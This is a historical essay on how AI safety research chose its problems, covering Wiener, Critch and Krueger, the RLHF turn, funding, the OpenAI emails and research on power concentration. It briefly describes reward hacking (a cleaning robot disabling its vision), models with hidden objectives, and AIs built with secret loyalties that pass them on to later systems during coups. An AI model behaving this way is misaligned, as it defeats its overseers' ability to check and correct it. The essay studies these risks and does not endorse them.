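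Wiener wrote about the people who control machines before he wrote about machines with the wrong purpose. In an open letter in the *Atlantic Monthly*, Wiener (1947) refused a request for information about controlled missiles. In August 1949 he wrote to the president of the American car workers' union (*Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*). He had just refused to advise a large company on automatic control, because he thought factories without workers would be disastrous "in the hands of the present industrial set-up". He suggested that the union either help produce the machines and keep the profits for labour, or try to suppress the idea. The next year, in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he warned that a small group might use machines to increase its control over everyone else.

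Wiener's case counts against any explanation in which concern about machines displaces concern about their owners. He was a mathematician at an elite university, as technical as any of AI safety's founders, yet he held both concerns. His concern about owners more likely came from his experience of military research during the Second World War than from friends in the labour movement, since he told the union's president that he had already tried repeatedly, without success, to interest labour leaders. The founders of AI safety had no comparable experience, which may be one reason they paid less attention to who would own the machines.

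His change of emphasis between 1949 and 1960 is easier to explain by technology than by social position. He was still an MIT professor, but by 1960 programs could learn to beat their programmers, and he built that year's article around this fact.

Wiener didn't get the idea from the founders, but they may have got it from him, in which case he and they count as one discovery instead of two. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) traces the fear of existential risk from AI back to cybernetics and Wiener's 1960 article. It shows a resemblance, but doesn't establish that Yudkowsky or Bostrom had read Wiener when they began. A LessWrong writer, in *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, was struck by how much the article overlapped with the site's own discussions, which suggests that Wiener was not a standard source there. Wiener credited the Victorian novelist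 Samuel Butler with predicting that machines might take control of mankind, so the general fear is older than either the circle or the modern theory of rational agents.

Wiener recognized the problem of wrong purposes without being part of the founders' circle or using expected utility theory, so neither was necessary for discovering it. But people can reach the same idea in different ways, so his example doesn't show which of the two led Yudkowsky and Bostrom to it.

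### Critch and Krueger's criticism from inside the field

Critch shared the founders' theory and belonged to their circle. He earned a doctorate in mathematics at Berkeley, co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, worked as an algorithmic stock trader and as a researcher at MIRI, and then joined Russell's research centre. Despite this background, he came to think AI safety had defined its problem too narrowly.

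He and David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher in Montreal, sorted situations by the number of people and AI systems involved. In "single/single delegation", one person or unified institution gives a task to one system. They observed that most technical work on catastrophic risk dealt with this case. They suggested a possible internalist explanation, that researchers focused on this case because it was conceptually simpler and already hard enough.

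They also offered more social explanations for why computer scientists had written so little about existential risk. They said that computer science had no habit of publishing the possible harms of new technology, and that the association with science fiction put some academics off.

Critch and Krueger argued that single/single delegation, in which one person delegates to one AI system, would not last. Once somebody could control a powerful system, outsiders would want a share of that control, and its creators might disagree about how to use it. The creators would also have a financial reason to sell copies, and competitors would try to build their own. The result would be many people and many systems, even if researchers had planned for only one of each.

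Critch and Krueger didn't claim to know whether society would cope. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol against chemicals that damage the ozone layer only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. But competing investors' trading algorithms helped cause the "flash crash" of the US stock market in May 2010. Critch and Krueger thought it prudent to study such interactions before they became dangerous. Even so, 12 of the 29 research directions they proposed were about single/single delegation, in which one human stakeholder delegates to one AI system.

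Critch did not reject the founders' theory. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, he scored ten research areas. He gave agent foundations, which studies decision theory and related mathematics, 8 out of 10 for educational value, the highest mark, because he thought it was best at exposing faulty assumptions. He gave it only 3 for direct helpfulness, while research on making AI developers accountable got 8. The theory can therefore lead someone to study conflicts among people as well as the problem of a single AI that disobeys.

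He shared the founders' theory and belonged to their circle, yet he chose a different problem, which counts against the strongest forms of both explanations. But he chose it about twenty years after they chose theirs. AI had changed by then and others had already worked on single/single delegation, so a researcher looking for a neglected question in 2020 would naturally look elsewhere.

He and Krueger also stopped short of studying power concentration in its own right. They limited their report to human extinction, which excludes a dictatorship that leaves most people alive. Their definition of a single stakeholder also covers any institution unified enough for an AI system to treat it as one person. A dictator's government could qualify, and an AI's faithful service to it would then count as successful delegation.

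### Small numbers and movable labels

Hanson and Drexler doubted the usual picture of misalignment, while Russell and the Chinese researchers accepted the danger, as the formal-lineage explanation predicts. But two doubters and two believers can be arranged among four cases in six ways, one of which fits the explanation exactly, so coincidence would produce this fit one time in six. Wiener does not fit the pattern, because he feared wrong purposes without using the founders' theory.

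The choice of cases also biases the comparison, because people remember Hanson and Drexler for disagreeing with the rest of the circle. The donor Jaan Tallinn also joined the circle without a background in decision theory, but he read Yudkowsky's essays and accepted that AI was dangerous. Adding him to the table would make the circle look more important.

A historian has even more freedom in choosing the labels. Hanson counts as someone with different tools because he is an economist, but he had worked on AI and Bayesian statistics, and economists use expected utility too. If he is instead counted as sharing the founders' theory, he becomes evidence that the theory doesn't produce the fear. Russell was outside the circle in 1995 and arguably inside it by 2015. If a historian tried three ways of classifying people, and each had an independent one-in-six chance of fitting by luck, the chance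 that at least one would fit would be 1 − (5/6)³, or 42 per cent.

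## The turn to machine-learning experiments after 2015

After 2015, AI safety researchers who had been proving theorems about ideal agents began to run experiments on neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting a large number of internal settings. Several leading researchers stayed in the field through this change. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who had written on LessWrong since 2010 and contributed to the theory of agents, became the best-known advocate of the new approach. Yudkowsky co-wrote an agenda for machine learning. Comparing the same people before and after the change avoids some of the arguments about how to label them. Their class, sex and race stayed the same, so these cannot explain the change. But the technology, the field's employers and its donors all changed within a few years, and their effects are harder to separate.

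### Problems that engineers could test

The new approach had an early and influential statement in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016). Three of the six authors worked at Google Brain, one at OpenAI and two at universities. They wanted problems that researchers could already study by experiment, and illustrated five of them with an imaginary cleaning robot:

- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
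- Reward hacking: the robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: the robot can't ask people about every object it might throw away, so it has to learn from occasional checks.
- Safe exploration: while experimenting with ways to mop, the robot puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: the robot learned to clean offices, and its habits are dangerous in a factory.

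Amodei and colleagues thought that talk of superintelligent machines was unnecessary here and could lead to imprecise speculation. They raised the off-switch problem in discussing side effects.

The problems that safety researchers studied after 2015 were still partly mathematical. One way to limit side effects is to penalise a robot for gaining influence, which requires a measure of influence. One such measure, empowerment, counts in bits how much an agent's choice of action determines what happens next. A robot that can put a cup on any of eight shelves has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. A robot that can press or not press a button has at most log₂ 2 = 1 bit, even if the button cuts off electricity to a million homes. A penalty based on empowerment would therefore restrain the robot with the cup more than the robot with the button. Researchers can look for a better measure on paper, but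 they can also test each candidate on a simulated robot.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" covered only accidents, which Amodei and colleagues defined as unintended and harmful behaviour. They supported work on security, fairness and policy but left it to others. A robot faithfully helping its owner to seize power would not count as an accident. Like the old programme, the new one therefore left out such cases, although most of its authors had different employers and used different methods.

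In November 2016 Christiano gave a more general argument for studying existing methods. He thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance that engineers would build human-level AI without discovering "any fundamentally new ideas about the nature of intelligence" (quoted in Richard Ngo, *What just happened?*, 2026). If so, researchers already knew roughly what they would have to align, and they would learn little by waiting. Work on existing systems would probably help even if AI later changed. And if aligning such systems proved impossible, people needed to know early, because they would then have to agree not to build them.

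MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, also responded to the progress in machine learning. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) surveyed eight research areas, and a MIRI talk that year, *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, started from the possibility that future AI would resemble current systems. But MIRI's researchers soon spent little time on this agenda. They mostly found its problems intractable, and many thought aligning AI would require a much deeper understanding of intelligence.

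### Learning goals from people's judgments

Christiano finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and went to OpenAI, where he eventually ran the team that worked on aligning language models, as Filan (2021) explains in introducing an interview with him. His main project there was reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People look at two outputs from a model and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each output a score that predicts these choices. In the usual version, the probability that people prefer output A to output B is

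P = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

so scores of 2 and 1 mean that people should choose A about 73 per cent of the time. The developers then train the first model to produce outputs with high scores.

AI safety's founders usually imagined that somebody would have to specify a machine's utility function. With RLHF, a network instead learns an approximation of what people want by training on their judgments. The mathematics of rational agents still applies, because the training raises the model's expected reward. But a network that earns a high reward in training need not be trying to earn it, just as a person can pass an exam without caring about the mark. The older theory described what an agent with a given goal would do, but explained little about which goals, if any, a network would acquire. Experiments could at least provide evidence about that.

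The best internalist explanation of the turn is that machines had become capable enough to experiment on. In 2000 none were, so theory was the only way to study the problem in any detail. By 2016 neural networks could recognise images, play video games and beat champions at Go. Researchers who cared only about preventing a catastrophe would have had good reason to start testing their ideas on them.

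### Money and computing power

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, gave OpenAI $30 million over three years. It said in *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) that it was writing about the grant largely because of its size and unusual structure. Good Ventures, the foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, acknowledged that most of OpenAI's work at the time was on advancing the state of the art. That October, MIRI received $3.75 million over three years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*. OpenAI's grant was eight times as large, though it also secured a board seat for Open Philanthropy's director, Holden Karnofsky, who joined to help oversee safety and governance.

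The writer Ben Hoffman predicted in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017) that OpenAI would draw attention and money away from MIRI and Bostrom's institute. He was wrong at least about Open Philanthropy, which became MIRI's largest donor.

The grant to OpenAI came too late to have caused the turn. Christiano first wrote about learning from human feedback in 2015, two years before he joined OpenAI full-time. The grant was also not a wholly outside influence, because Amodei and Christiano advised Open Philanthropy while working at OpenAI. A donor who asks researchers what is worth funding will tend to fund what those researchers already believe in. Some of the money was also meant for less conventional research. In his call for proposals, *AI alignment topics*, Christiano expected to fund either subjects outside the usual machine-learning research or people with unusual backgrounds.

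Computing power gave companies a stronger hold on the field. Experiments on small networks were cheap, but the RLHF researchers soon wanted to work with large language models. According to Ngo, Geoffrey Irving, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, recalled that his team struggled to make these models follow instructions and then decided, "let's just make the language models stronger". Amodei led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 specialised processors, partly on the grounds that safety research needed more capable models. Few universities or charities could have paid for that, so researchers who agreed that safety research needed such models had to work at a company or depend on one for access.

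### An insider's account

Ngo joined Google's AI laboratory DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, and wrote his retrospective after leaving both. He argues that safety researchers did so much to advance AI at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic that "alignment research" lost most of its meaning. In his view, they could justify almost any project by its indirect benefits, and many chose the justification that suited their wish for influence, money or prestige.

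Ngo's most specific evidence concerns WebGPT, an OpenAI system that let a language model search the internet. He remembers John Schulman, a co-author of the 2016 paper, presenting it as an alignment project on the grounds that a model that could look things up would be more honest. Several researchers joined for safety reasons. A member of the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". Ngo tells a similar story about Irving, who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, helped persuade the laboratory to build large language models, and then led work on a chatbot trained with human feedback.

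A commenter who had been on OpenAI's reinforcement-learning team remembered telling the people involved that the honesty argument was obviously bad. This supports Ngo's claim that those people used the argument, but it also shows that colleagues could reject it and keep their jobs. Another commenter, who had worked in communications and policy at DeepMind, recalled that staff were supposed to answer questions about existential risk by calling such talk unhelpful alarmism. Managers relaxed this only after months of internal argument. Working at a company could thus discourage people from talking about catastrophe as well as reward them for working on it.

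Ngo's testimony is most convincing when it embarrasses him. He admits that he joined OpenAI largely for money, prestige and closeness to power, and once downvoted a post criticising AI companies because he feared alienating OpenAI. He is a weaker witness to other people's motives. He says he doesn't treat their stated reasons as authoritative, and after readers pointed to evidence that OpenAI had delayed an important paper for about six months, he withdrew his claim that Amodei had been unwilling to hold it back. He also now works on the theory of agents and wants others to join him, which gives him a reason to think poorly of the experiments that replaced it. But resentment after leaving doesn't explain his whole view, because he had already described the safety community as unusually inclined to seek power in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (Ngo, 2024), which he wrote while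 at OpenAI.

One commenter objected that if prestige explained why people worked on RLHF, it was surprising that Christiano and his colleague Jacob Hilton left OpenAI for a small institute devoted to theory. Ngo replied that the rewards of working at an AI company diminish after a few years. That may be true, but then his explanation fits both staying and leaving, much as Forman's defenders could count both an admission and its absence as evidence.

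Rewards can also change what a field studies without changing anyone's mind. A member of a research group in Prague wrote in reply to Ngo that in early 2023 the group had seen several ways to make language models more capable. It published none of them and continued its theoretical work, then had trouble keeping staff and finding money. Suppose half of a field's researchers do work that improves products and their numbers grow by 50 per cent a year, while the other half grow by 10 per cent. After five years, researchers doing work that improves products will make up more than 80 per cent of the field, even if nobody has switched topics or argued in bad faith. The Prague group is only one case, described by one of its own members, and its funding has grown since the start of 2026. But this explanation doesn't depend on guesses about motives, and a historian could test it with employment records.

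### Christiano's defence

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on RLHF, arguing that researchers make progress by solving simple problems before harder ones, and that nobody could tell where RLHF would fail until somebody had built it. He added that more ambitious proposals needed the same components. One such proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, who rewards the winner. He also argued that engineers who had never put an alignment method into practice would be badly prepared to do so in an emergency.

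He did not think the work had accelerated AI much. He guessed that he was among the 100 people who had accelerated it most between 2017 and 2020, but not among the top ten, and that he had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. He thought others would have developed RLHF anyway, and that holding it back would have hidden how capable the models were, so investment would have arrived later and more suddenly. Ngo answers that safety researchers used this argument to justify speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness, which left hardly anything to slow progress afterwards.

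In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Oliver Habryka said he thought Christiano had badly underestimated RLHF's effect on business. Habryka credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success, and guessed that ChatGPT had done as much to advance AI as $10 billion of investment. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and the public hadn't realised how good language models had become. He thought ordinary training on examples of good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

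Habryka and Christiano turned out to disagree less than it had seemed. Habryka estimated total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so his $10 billion was 2 to 5 per cent of it, a share Christiano was willing to accept. Christiano thought that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks, while Habryka thought eight to sixteen. Ngo sided with Habryka, citing OpenAI's finding that people preferred the answers of a model trained with human feedback to those of a model more than 100 times its size. But the smaller model had trained on the preferences of the same kind of judges, and Ngo conceded that allowing for this might reduce the advantage considerably.

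Christiano's claim that others would have developed RLHF anyway matters more for the history of the field than the number of weeks. If he is right, commercial demand was enough to produce the method, and concern about safety explains only who developed it and how early. His defence of his motives therefore strengthens the case for explaining the field's direction by its social context.

Ngo and Christiano also give different reasons why more ambitious methods did not soon replace RLHF. Ngo thinks the next step "never came" because companies rewarded what they could use. Christiano wrote that he had expected debate and similar methods to start working on fairly small language models, and had underestimated the necessary size by a factor of about 100. If size was the obstacle, research on debate should have flourished once companies had much larger models. Ngo reports that Anthropic instead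 handed more and more of the checking to AI systems. This counts somewhat against Christiano's explanation, although new evidence about which methods work could also have changed Anthropic's plans.

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's team on scalable oversight, gave Ngo an internalist reply. He argued that many of the most obvious faults in AI products are failures of alignment, so any progress on alignment will make products more valuable. He also argued that skipping simple methods would make the research worse science, because nobody could tell whether a complicated method was adding anything. A co-author of *Safetywashing* reported in the same discussion that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated closely with models' general capabilities. We would expect this correlation if Marks is right, but also if companies and donors favoured safety research that improved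 products, so it cannot by itself show which explanation is correct.

### The rise and fall of the FTX Future Fund

A sudden change in funding could help separate these explanations. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, began giving large sums to AI safety through the FTX Future Fund. The exchange went bankrupt that November, and the fund dissolved after less than a year. The fund's collapse had nothing to do with which research was promising, so it is a closer parallel to the arrival of women at men's universities than an ordinary decision by a donor would be.

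As with the universities, a historian would need to compare groups that lost money when FTX collapsed in November 2022 with similar groups that never had FTX money. Comparing the whole field before and after the collapse would not separate the loss of funding from trends that affected both kinds of group, especially since OpenAI released ChatGPT that same month. If money had little influence on topics, the groups that lost it should have shrunk without changing what they studied.

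Nobody appears to have published this comparison. Data on conference papers from 2020 to 2025 cover the right years, but a historian would have to match them with lists of grants. Replacement funding could also hide the effect. For example, Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* records a grant of $5.16 million to a research and field-building organisation in the month FTX failed. Because the FTX fund was short-lived, it may have affected who entered the field more than what established researchers studied.

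### Timing, direction and speed

By 2026 AI companies had become major employers of safety researchers, alongside charities, universities and government institutes. Coefficient Giving's grants are public, but companies rarely disclose what they spend on safety staff, so it is hard to tell how much of the field's money comes from companies and how much from grants. Individual accounts give some idea of the incentives. One participant in the discussion of Ngo's essay expected to earn about ten times as much in a job making AI more capable. Marks recommended several employers outside the companies, including the research organisations METR and Redwood Research and the British and American governments' AI institutes. He also said that he publishes less than he used to, partly because some results would reveal how Anthropic trains its models or make competitors' products more valuable.

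Progress in machine learning best explains the timing of the turn. In 2016 researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, two universities and MIRI all proposed ways to study the safety of learning systems, although they had different employers and donors. Open Philanthropy's largest grants came later. But the same progress also led companies to hire researchers, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had six authors, three of whom already worked for Google. The effects of technical success and commercial demand therefore can't be fully separated, even at the start.

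Both ideas and social context help explain the direction these experiments took. Neural networks gave researchers a reason to do experiments, but they could have done many kinds. RLHF grew from a first step into a standard part of building chatbots because it made them more useful, and companies had less reason to pay for methods that would matter only for much more capable systems. A salary doesn't seem to have given Christiano the idea, since he had it before OpenAI employed him full-time. He also returned to theory in 2021, before ChatGPT made the method famous.

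Money and computing power probably mattered most to how quickly the field turned to experiments. MIRI had a machine-learning agenda in the same year as Amodei and colleagues, but it had no product to improve and no access to a company's computers, and the agenda faded. OpenAI went from its first experiments with human feedback to ChatGPT in about five years. The comparison is imperfect because MIRI's researchers also doubted that this kind of work could succeed. But even researchers who believed in it could not have trained models as large as ChatGPT's without a company's money.

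## The late arrival of power concentration on the agenda

Neither the theorists of the 2000s nor the experimenters who followed them researched power concentration. AI safety researchers published little about it until around 2025. The timing could help explain why, because whatever had held the subject back should have changed shortly before then. But first we need to check that the field really had neglected it.

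### How few people worked on it

According to *Extreme power concentration*, a guide by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, "a few dozen people at a handful of organisations" were trying to reduce the risk, and even fewer did so full-time. As of September 2025, the charity knew of only one public round of grants for such work, worth $4 million. Since the start of 2024, Coefficient Giving alone has given about fifty times as much to groups working on advanced AI. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because 80,000 Hours also mentions private funding and some of Coefficient Giving's grants may have paid for research on power concentration.

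The charity counted people informally, and it had a reason to favour a low number because it recommends problems partly for being neglected. But even if five times as many people worked on the subject as the charity had heard of, they would still number only a couple of hundred in a field with thousands of authors.

The academic literature shows the same gap, though less clearly. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mainly peer-reviewed papers from a search completed in November 2023 and sorted them into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with "noise and outliers", such as corrupted inputs that make a classifier fail. None of the eight types was power concentration.

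But their method could hardly have found it. They searched for papers on AI that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and dropped any paper whose stated motivation didn't include a clear need for safe algorithms. A law professor's article on AI and the separation of powers would probably have failed both tests. They also based their risk types on a list from DeepMind and left out forums such as LessWrong, where AI safety's founders did much of their writing.

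The review also shows that the founders' own problem was a small part of this literature. The rarest of the eight types was "undesirable behaviour", which included corrigibility and the few papers about existential risk. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) presents the same data and notes that only a very small fraction of the papers dealt explicitly with extinction. Misaligned goals got more attention under "lack of control enforcement", the fourth most common type. But most researchers publishing peer-reviewed safety papers were working on unreliable software, so a fear of rogue superintelligence can't be what kept them from studying power. The question of why people chose misalignment over power concentration applies mainly to the founders, their forums and their donors.

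### Where researchers drew the boundary

Some research on power concentration already existed but wasn't called AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that a project should count as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Research on the private concentration of power meets that definition, and their examples include a 2021 work by Kate Crawford, who had criticised the field in the New York Times. Yet safety researchers often treat such work as marginal or part of another field.

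Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe two narrower ideas of AI safety that conflict with their definition. One limits the field to catastrophes caused by future systems. That would exclude most research on the power of Google or Facebook today, but it shouldn't exclude research on a dictatorship that rules through AI, which would be a catastrophe by most standards. The other treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. This excludes much more, because engineers check whether a system behaves as intended, and a system that helps its owner seize power may be behaving as intended.

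The boundary can greatly change the figures. Suppose 1,000 people study misalignment, 40 study how AI might help someone seize a government, and 400 study the power of technology companies. Misalignment then has 25 times as many researchers as power concentration if the last group doesn't count, and 2.3 times as many if it does.

Including the last group would fill only part of the gap. A lawyer who studies Google's share of the advertising market is not studying whether a president with an automated army would still need soldiers. 80,000 Hours says that many people in governments, courts and universities work to limit power in general, but that few of them consider how advanced AI might affect it. According to Harding and Kirk-Giannini, much research on power and legitimacy falls outside even their broad definition because it concerns who has the right to rule rather than how to reduce harm.

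The boundary between AI safety and AI ethics also needs explaining. It is partly a social fact, because it affects what researchers read, whom they work with and which experts politicians consult. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) lists four ways in which people in the two fields deal with the tensions between them: radical confrontation, disengagement, compartmentalised coexistence and critical bridging. A safety researcher who takes any of the first three approaches could easily regard power as a subject for AI ethics.

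### What the founders had already noticed

AI safety's founders did mention the danger of concentrated power. Bostrom's 2002 article *Existential Risks* listed a repressive world government among the ways humanity could lose its future, and noted that a small group might establish one if it controlled the first superintelligence and chose its goals. He later used "singleton" for any world order with a single decision-maker at the top, whether a democratic world government, a dictator or a machine. He did not think a singleton was bad in itself, since it could prevent wars and dangerous races.

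Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that a machine should follow humanity's wishes was partly an answer to the same worry about concentrated power. He wanted to keep the programmers from hijacking humanity's future and to avoid giving people a reason to fight over the machine. Drexler had warned in 1986 about rulers who no longer needed their people, and Wiener had worried about the owners of machines before that.

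Ignorance therefore can't explain why the founders wrote so little about power. Bostrom and Yudkowsky each gave the subject a few pages and then returned to writing about the machine's goals. None of the early remarks about power led to a research programme.

### The OpenAI emails

Fear of concentrated power was one of the founders' reasons for starting OpenAI in 2015. Many of their emails became public through a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of the founders, brought against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. A LessWrong reader collected them in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

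In June 2015 Altman suggested to Musk that they try to build general AI before anyone else did and use it for "individual empowerment", which he thought was the safest version of the future. He proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it for the good of the world. When it wasn't obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied, "Agree on all," and neither man mentioned that the plan, though meant to spread power, would leave the hardest decisions to five wealthy people.

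The founders first hoped to spread power by sharing their research. In March 2016 Greg Brockman, another founder, suggested telling a journalist that many AI agents of about equal ability could restrain any one bad actor. But this remedy for power concentration conflicted with the usual remedy for misalignment. In January 2016 someone had sent Musk a post from Scott Alexander's blog about whether AI should be open. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, summarised the worry that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, and progress is sudden, publishing everything helps an unscrupulous person build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed.

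By September 2017 OpenAI's founders wanted to set up a company to raise money. Musk proposed a seven-member board on which he would appoint four members and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold the other three seats. He expected the board to grow to about 16 members, which would reduce his share of the votes from 57 to 25 per cent. But under his rules, each new member needed the approval of all but one of the existing members, so his appointees could have kept the board at seven for as long as he liked.

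On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk, objecting that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (artificial general intelligence). They said OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They reminded Musk that he feared such a dictatorship under Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and said it was a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator himself. Musk replied nine minutes later that discussions were over.

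The *Verified First Amended Complaint* (2024), which Musk's lawyers filed in November, quotes his reply but not the warning that provoked it. OpenAI (2024) published the full exchange in December, and ABC News reported it in *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. Both sides selected emails that helped their case. Musk's lawyers also quoted OpenAI's promise in its charter to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power" and accused it of breaking its commitments. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that a jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 because he had sued too late. The jury therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose.

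Brockman and Sutskever were also bargaining for a share of control, so they had a reason to describe Musk's terms as unfavorably as possible. The email is still good evidence that they had thought of the danger by 2017, and even better evidence of why they had kept quiet. They admitted that planning for success had seemed too presumptuous, that they had feared losing Musk as a partner, and that the prospect of making money within two or three years had influenced them: "we thought that our equity is good enough, so why worry?"

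The explanation from interest depends on private records like this one, and it has none for AI safety's first founders. This record shows Brockman and Sutskever putting off a question about power because the answer might lose them money and an ally. It doesn't show that Bostrom or Yudkowsky did the same, since neither was negotiating over shares in a company. Brockman and Sutskever did eventually raise the question, at the risk of losing their largest donor.

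The emails are evidence against the idea that wealthy technologists cannot imagine a dictatorship under AI. These men readily imagined one, though usually with someone else in charge. Musk feared one led by Hassabis, and Brockman and Sutskever feared one led by either Hassabis or Musk.

OpenAI's leaders tried to prevent a concentration of power through company law, with a non-profit structure, a charter and the rejection of Musk's terms, but they did not make it a research question. John Schulman was on OpenAI's staff when it launched, and six months later he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper covered only accidents. A researcher could run an experiment on a cleaning robot, but it was much less clear what experiment would show how to prevent a dictatorship.

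### Reasons for putting misalignment first

In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that more effort should go into controlling AI because "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." This is a blunt version of the internalist argument that control comes before misuse, because nobody can use a machine to rule if they can't control it.

How far this justifies neglecting power concentration depends on how likely people are to lose control. Let p be the probability that they do, and q the probability that a small group seizes power if they don't. The probability of a human seizure of power is then (1 − p) × q. With q at 0.3, an invented figure, the results are:

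| Chance of losing control of AI (p) | Chance that a small group seizes power |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 0.24 |

Misalignment and a human seizure of power are equally likely when p = q / (1 + q), which is about 0.23 here. Someone who puts p at 0.2 should therefore consider the seizure more likely, while someone who puts it at 0.9 should consider misalignment 30 times as likely as the seizure. Yudkowsky expected the first self-improving AI to gain almost unlimited power by default, and given that belief, he had good reason to rank misalignment first.

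The table also shows that progress on misalignment makes power concentration more likely. Reducing p from 0.9 to 0.5 raises the chance of a seizure of power from 3 to 15 per cent. Similarly, 80,000 Hours argues that people who want power may hesitate to use AI for a coup if they think it might turn on them.

A ranking also depends on how bad each outcome would be. Rose Hadshar, who wrote the 80,000 Hours guide, says in *New 80k problem profile* that some people consider extreme power concentration acceptable or even good, either because it could prevent an AI takeover or because any dictator would eventually reflect on morality and do the right thing. She also gives the counterargument that a lone dictator might be eccentric or never reflect at all. One commenter on her post was optimistic because people's selfish wants are limited, so someone who controlled whole galaxies would have plenty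 left over for everyone else. A person who accepts this will think a dictatorship much less bad than extinction. But the argument only holds if the dictator isn't cruel, and 80,000 Hours points out that people willing to seize power are likely to have other bad traits.

Other people doubted that they could do anything useful. Even in its guide, 80,000 Hours advises most readers to keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly. It warns that publicity could give ambitious people the idea of seizing power, or push them to do it before someone else does. Stricter government oversight of AI companies might also prevent a coup by a chief executive but make one by officials easier. People who already want to ban superintelligent AI may see no need for separate work on power concentration, since they think a ban would deal with that too. Another commenter on Hadshar's post called such a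 ban the best solution. Hadshar replied that AI might make power dangerously concentrated well before it became superintelligent.

These are respectable reasons, but most of them come from people writing in 2025 or later. Brockman's remark is from the period, though he was running a company, not choosing a research topic. The estimate of p is a judgment, and the founders' friends and surroundings could have influenced it. So even if the argument for ranking misalignment first is sound, social context may still explain why its main premise seemed obvious.

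### What changed around 2025

Hadshar names three works as the best on power concentration so far. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, appeared in January 2025, and the other two followed in April. Hadshar wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* with Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, and Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine wrote *The Intelligence Curse*. Her guide combines several routes by which a few people could gain control.

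The quickest way to seize power is a coup. Small forces have sometimes succeeded when nobody stopped them. In 1967, 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, and in 1981, 10 soldiers carried out a coup in Ghana. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, but an automated army could change that by replacing the soldiers who might refuse to take part. Commanders might train military AI to obey a head of state rather than the law. A company might build in a secret loyalty to its own leaders, which its AI systems could pass on to the systems they helped to develop. Someone might also hack the military systems.

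The slower routes to concentrated power are economic. Governments have a selfish reason to keep citizens healthy and educated, because citizens work and pay taxes. If AI companies provided most of the revenue, that reason would disappear. A country could also outgrow the others. If it began with half of the world's output and grew by 30 per cent a year while everyone else grew by 3 per cent, it would have 99 per cent after about 20 years.

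Drexler's argument that rulers might no longer need their people was almost forty years old. Other parts of the new research came from work on misalignment. An AI with a secret loyalty resembles a misaligned AI that hides its goals, except that a person chose the goals. Hadshar's recommended remedies include auditing models for hidden objectives. This supports an internalist account of the form the research took, but it does not explain why the research appeared in 2025, because most of the ideas had been available for years.

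Progress in AI explains the timing better. By 2025 companies were selling systems that followed instructions fairly well and did useful work, which made an obedient artificial workforce easier to imagine than a godlike AI that no one could control. A researcher who had lowered p for that reason would have moved down the table, towards the point where human rulers are the greater danger. Experiments had also become possible. Researchers had deliberately trained models with hidden objectives, though so far only simple ones that auditors could easily detect. However, ChatGPT had been public since November 2022, so progress alone doesn't explain a delay of about two years.

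Political events in the US are another possible explanation. They may have won the new papers a larger audience, but they came too late to have started the work. Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025 and gave Musk, by then the owner of a rival AI company, a prominent role in cutting the federal government. *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared that same month, so most of it must have been written in 2024.

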